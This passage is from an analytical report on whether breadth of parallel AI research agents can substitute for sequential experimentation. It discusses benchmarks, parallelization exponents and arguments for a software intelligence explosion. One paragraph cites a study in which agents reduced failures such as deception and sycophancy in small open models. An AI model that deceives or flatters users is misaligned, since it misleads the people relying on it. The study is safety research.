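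|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 |

The minimal loop gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat independent attempts that used one of Smith's two prompts. The full method did worse than independent attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. Its formal steps also did not make the agent good at forecasting. In the versions that required a prediction, the score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time.

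The minimal loop lost its advantage on new data. On a separate test of 53 proteins, its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best independent attempt and 0.877 for the full method. Some runs had fitted the small test so closely that their later programs did much worse on the larger one.

Smith tested one model on one task, which is too little to support Smith's conclusion that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what a model already knows. The results do show that an agent made to write down hypotheses may not learn from them. The formal steps in Smith's loop were meant to make the agent change its next experiments in response to earlier results, as the stronger models in Prime Intellect's test did.

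Agents compared more favorably with people in Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that agents can find useful methods when they have a clear score. But a researcher's idea is only a starting point, so the result doesn't show what the researchers would have achieved by running experiments and revising their ideas for as long as the agents did.

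### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison between parallel attempts and human iteration would give both sides the same budget, tools and starting knowledge. The studies above vary widely in how closely they do this.

| Comparison | Budget | Tools | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | Equal hours, but experts cost far more | Same task environments | New tasks for both sides |
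| Jaffe and Sherburn | Equal GPU time, but experts cost 32 times as much | Same GPU and coding agent | Unpublished tasks, and experts read the literature first |
| METR's speedrun curves | Dollars, but without human GPU costs | Agents had 32 GPUs, while people mostly used one | Agents started from human records |
| Prime Intellect's offline runs | Not matched | Similar training code | People could share new ideas, while agents could not |
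| RegNet and EfficientNet | Search costs not matched | Same training recipe | Both built on human designs |
| Smith and FunSearch | Not matched | Different models and evaluators | Different problems |
| Smith's loops and independent attempts | Equal numbers of scored programs, but the full method used far more tokens than independent attempts and the minimal loop used fewer | Same model and evaluator | Same model, with different prompts |

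Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison matches agents and people most closely, but both sides iterate, so it doesn't test breadth. RE-Bench includes breadth, but each person worked for only eight hours. METR's speedrun curves cover months of human work and come closest to testing whether agents' returns flatten sooner than people's. They suggest that agents' returns did flatten sooner, for models available in mid-2026 and on a problem where people had already made most of the easy improvements. The size of the human advantage is much less certain, because it is based on contributors' memories of how long they worked and a language model's guesses about the rest.

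## Can breadth replace a chain of dependent experiments?

If a company could run millions of AI researchers, research would speed up enormously, provided that running many experiments at once could do the work of many successive rounds. The argument that it could has four steps:

1. Copying AI labor is cheap.
2. Many copies can try many branches of research at once.
3. An evaluator can pick the best branch.
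4. The same progress therefore takes fewer successive rounds.

### What each step requires

The most secure claim is that copies of a model take little computing power to run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it. The chips that trained one could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But if the first capable systems needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the time needed to fall soon afterwards.

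Trying many branches at once requires chips to run both the experiments and the model copies. The branches also have to differ, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, drew several objections of this kind, including one commenter's warning that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

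The evaluator has to identify the branch that will eventually matter, and errors in its scores do more harm as the search widens. Another commenter asked whether researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2-sized models, which may have been too weak to show any benefit. The post's author replied that some ideas from small models, such as the Transformer, have lasted through large increases in scale.

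The conclusion about fewer rounds is the weakest part, because some experiments can't be designed until earlier results are in. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them run more tests in parallel, but someone has to develop the simulator first.

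### The cost of skipping rounds

Breadth can replace some rounds, but the number of experiments required rises steeply. Suppose a project needs ten decisions, each with ten options, and the best option at each stage depends on the earlier choices. Testing one stage at a time takes ten rounds of ten experiments. Settling two decisions in one round means testing all 100 combinations.

| Decisions settled per round | Rounds | Experiments per round | Total experiments |
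|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

In this example, halving the number of rounds takes five times as many experiments as settling one decision per round, which may well be worthwhile. Finishing in two rounds takes 2,000 times as many. The speedup grows only with the logarithm of the number of experiments per round, because settling one more decision per round makes each round ten times larger.

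Trammell gives an extreme case. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with current technology would take a structure so large that light could not have crossed it since the universe began.

The example understates what breadth can do when one result reveals a lot about other options. In the small architecture space described earlier, Wen and colleagues needed two rounds to match a long evolutionary search. Good judgment also helps. If a researcher could rule out seven of the ten options at each stage in advance, a round of about 6,600 experiments would settle eight decisions instead of three.

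### Fifty times the workers, five times the speed

Economists often describe the returns to more researchers with a power law:

speed of progress ∝ Rᵃ,

where R is the number of researchers and a, the parallelization exponent, is usually below one. An exponent of 1 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Lower values allow for duplicated work and the effort of coordination, sometimes called the "stepping on toes" effect.

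*Slow corporations* gives an example with an exponent of 0.4. Fifty times as many workers then speed up progress by a factor of 50^0.4, or 4.8, about the same as making the original workers five times faster. A tenfold speedup would take about 316 times as many workers.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, the same fiftyfold increase gives a speedup of 3.2, and with 0.7 it gives 15. The evidence for 0.4 is thin. The author calls it about the harshest penalty they have heard of and believes it came from studies of software engineering. Two earlier results in this report imply milder penalties. SkyPilot's estimate of a ninefold speedup with 16 GPUs corresponds to an exponent of 0.79, and the optimization program whose speedup was roughly the square root of the number of processors had an exponent of about 0.5. But both results are for processors running a search,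 not for thousands of researchers.

The post itself compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing budget.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
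| Computing budget | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The author expects readers to agree that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp. Unless today's staffing levels are somehow special, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain. The author estimates that gain at 10 times or more, with a best guess of about 20.

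Most of the extra labor in this argument comes from faster thinking. With an exponent of 0.4, the additional workers are worth a fivefold increase in speed, while faster thinking gives a 50-fold increase. Faster thinking lets each researcher take more steps in sequence, so the example is better evidence that depth is valuable than that breadth can replace it.

Experiments would also be much scarcer at AutomatedCorp, which has one H100-year of computing for each year that one researcher works, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Its staff could think much longer about each experiment but could test far fewer branches per person. One commenter therefore objected that the number of experiments near the frontier scale may be the real limit. The author suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, which would make room for more experiments near that size. The author estimates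 that this might mean using a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

Another commenter doubted that the two steps were symmetric, because AI companies have organized their work around today's ratio of staff to chips. A company suddenly given SlowCorp's resources would do badly partly because its methods were designed for a different ratio. A company that had always worked under those limits would have automated more of its experiments, so its results would better show the value of extra labor.

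### Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel work

A power law with a constant exponent has no upper limit. With an exponent of 0.4, every hundredfold increase in researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 6.3, no matter how many there already are. Trammell argues that this is implausible because the tools available at any moment limit how much research effort can be useful at once.

He therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, which is everything that helps researchers divide work, carry it out together and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If today's tools could keep only 10,000 researchers usefully busy, having a million would add nothing until the tools improved.

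Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we may learn little about the other limit from historical data. He distinguishes three cases for when AI systems do the research and their numbers grow quickly.

- **The technology keeps up with research inputs.** The usual models still apply, and progress can accelerate as they predict.
- **It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs.** Progress still accelerates without limit in the model, but more slowly.
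- **It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Past growth rates can still be evidence against an explosion. If the quality of AI algorithms had grown more slowly than research inputs, there would be no explosion with a fixed stock of chips in Trammell's model either. Faster growth in quality than in inputs would not be enough to predict an explosion in that model, because the outcome would also depend on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

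Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could see when additional agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. A long search slows down both because the parallel workers overlap and because the remaining improvements get harder to find. Comparing populations that start from the same code and run for the same period helps to separate these two causes.

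The experiment would also have to control for computing power. If 1,000 agents shared the chips previously used by ten, progress might slow because each agent could run fewer experiments, even if they coordinated perfectly. Giving every agent its own chips would test coordination better but cost far more. The closest existing evidence is a limited test by Wang and colleagues, in which single teams did worse when they grew from 64 to 100 agents.

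### Easier coordination and better judgment

Human organizations may be a poor guide to how well AI researchers would work together. Trammell acknowledges that new copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects that replacing people with AI systems could bring a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together productively. There would still be a limit, though a higher one, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could reach it.

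Copies with identical weights can easily interpret one another's work, but they tend to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI developers may eventually be able to make their systems more varied than a human team by fine-tuning them and letting different copies learn different things. Until then, giving each copy a different assignment only partly solves the problem if they all judge the results the same way.

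Better research judgment could matter more than additional copies. Trammell notes that AI systems may improve their judgment much faster than people can. A system that chooses more promising experiments needs fewer branches in each round, while extra copies with the old judgment mostly try less promising experiments. This agrees with the results on MLE-bench and RE-Bench, where using a better model helped as much as making many repeated attempts.

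But judgment may itself depend on a chain of experiments. A commenter on *Slow corporations* argued that researchers acquire it mostly through experience with experiments. If so, a million copies could share what one of them learned, but they would still have to wait for the experiments it learned from. Training on records of past research might shorten that wait, at least for problems similar to earlier ones.

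### Forethought's case for rapid acceleration

Forethought's argument can hold even if returns to parallel work diminish steeply. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and suggests that full automation of AI research might cut this to roughly one or two months, a speedup of three to six times. Going from 4,000 leading researchers to the equivalent of 4 million would produce that speedup if the pace of progress scaled with the number of researchers raised to a power of only 0.16 to 0.26.

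The larger claim is that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Forethought illustrates this with a model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in 1.5 months, and if the pattern continues, the doublings keep getting faster. If it takes six papers instead, they need three months, and progress slows.

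That model leaves out losses from parallel work. With an exponent of 0.4, two researchers would write only 1.32 papers a month between them, so three papers would take 2.3 months and progress would slow down even in the favorable case. With an exponent of 0.7, three papers would take 1.8 months and progress would still accelerate. Progress switches from slowing down to accelerating at an exponent just under 0.6.

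Forethought's evidence from real research is less vulnerable to this objection. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that software efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. Any value above one implies acceleration once AI does all the research, although the uncertainty range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, so it already includes losses from duplicated work. It applies to a vastly larger AI workforce only if the returns to adding researchers keep following the same pattern, an assumption Trammell rejects. It also covers only the efficiency of training image models, so applying it to the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run requires a further assumption.

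Forethought examines two other bottlenecks: limited computing power for experiments, and the months it takes to train each new generation of models. It argues that better algorithms make both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both can become shorter over time. If a three-month run needed half as much computation, the same chips could finish it in six weeks. Each step would take less time, but a company still couldn't skip any of them. Forethought also observes that developers tend to prefer using efficiency gains to train more capable models, so shortening the runs would mean giving up part of that benefit.

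### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent result in theoretical computer science might seem to test breadth against depth. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

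*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The disclosure does not specify the number of agents, the number of attempts, the length of the successful run, or whether the 14 million tokens include failed attempts.

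OpenAI announced its result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize the work of understanding them. It is not clear how many agents or attempts OpenAI used, or how long the successful run took.

A total token count is too little to tell a long chain of reasoning from a wide search. At 100 tokens a second, for example, one agent would write 14 million tokens in about 39 hours, while 100 agents working in parallel would write the same total in about 23 minutes.

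More detailed disclosures don't settle the question either. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* reports an 88-hour run on a different problem. The total is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time for one agent. That doesn't mean a single agent would have needed a century, because many of the 10,000 may have duplicated one another's work or followed dead ends.

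Anthropic described how a research version of Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After a second prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which went much deeper and ran a total of 2,400 commands, or about 40 each. This fits the view that following up some attempts works better than making many shallow ones. But the second session also used many agents in parallel, and Anthropic did not compare it with a session that used only one agent.

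To separate the effects, a company would have to publish the number of failed runs, show which steps relied on earlier results, and repeat the search with fewer agents and the same total number of tokens. Even then, mathematics would be an unusually favorable case for breadth. Lean can check a proof exactly, although *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. An agent can also follow a line of proof without waiting for a model to train, whereas many machine learning ideas can't be judged without a training run.
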